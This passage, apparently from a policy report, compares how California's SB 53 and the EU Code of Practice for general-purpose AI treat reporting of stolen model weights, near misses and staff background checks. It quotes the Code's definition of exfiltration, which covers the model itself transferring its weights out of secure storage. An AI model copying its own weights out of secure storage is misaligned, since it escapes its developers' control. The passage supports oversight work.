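Laws and official codes could provide the missing data on leaks and near misses, but the current rules have large gaps. California's law on advanced AI models, SB 53, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law took its final form on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation.

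According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Under that definition, a company would not have to report a theft until somebody was hurt. None of the six leaks is known to have caused death or injury, so none would have qualified.

Large developers have 15 days after discovering a qualifying incident to report it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The California Legislature exempted the reports from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised annual totals, as Mayer Brown notes. These totals won't show what a developer could have measured before a theft.

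The EU's rules cover thefts of weights more directly. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025; GPAI means general-purpose AI) promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of weights, within five days of learning that their model was involved, even if nobody has been injured. They also promise to send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act.

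The code applies only to the most capable general-purpose models, so it would not cover a small image generator like NovelAI's. It defines exfiltration as the model itself or an "unauthorised actor" accessing or transferring weights "from their secure storage". This clearly covers a thief in a company's network, but it may not cover an approved researcher who shares files from a university computer, because the researcher was authorised to have them and no one breached the developer's storage. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes in *EU AI Act* that the code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents.

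Some of the code's other measures apply before a leak. Companies have to describe their security measures to the European Commission's AI Office and explain how far they follow relevant guidance, such as RAND's study. *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*, an article from the security professionals' association ASIS International, adds that companies have to check the backgrounds of employees and contractors who could read or change unreleased weights. A company could use the share of these people who have passed a check as an indicator. However, as with LLaMA's applicants, a person can pass and still leak the files.

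The code's treatment of near misses may be its most useful part for testing indicators. It defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. The final report on an incident must include a root cause analysis and any relevant patterns, such as data on near misses. A company must also update its model report if a near miss seriously weakens the case that the model's risks are acceptable. Over time, the AI Office could learn how often a warning comes before a theft and how often nothing follows. Outsiders may not be able to, because the code provides for public summaries of companies' safety frameworks and model reports but not of their incident reports.
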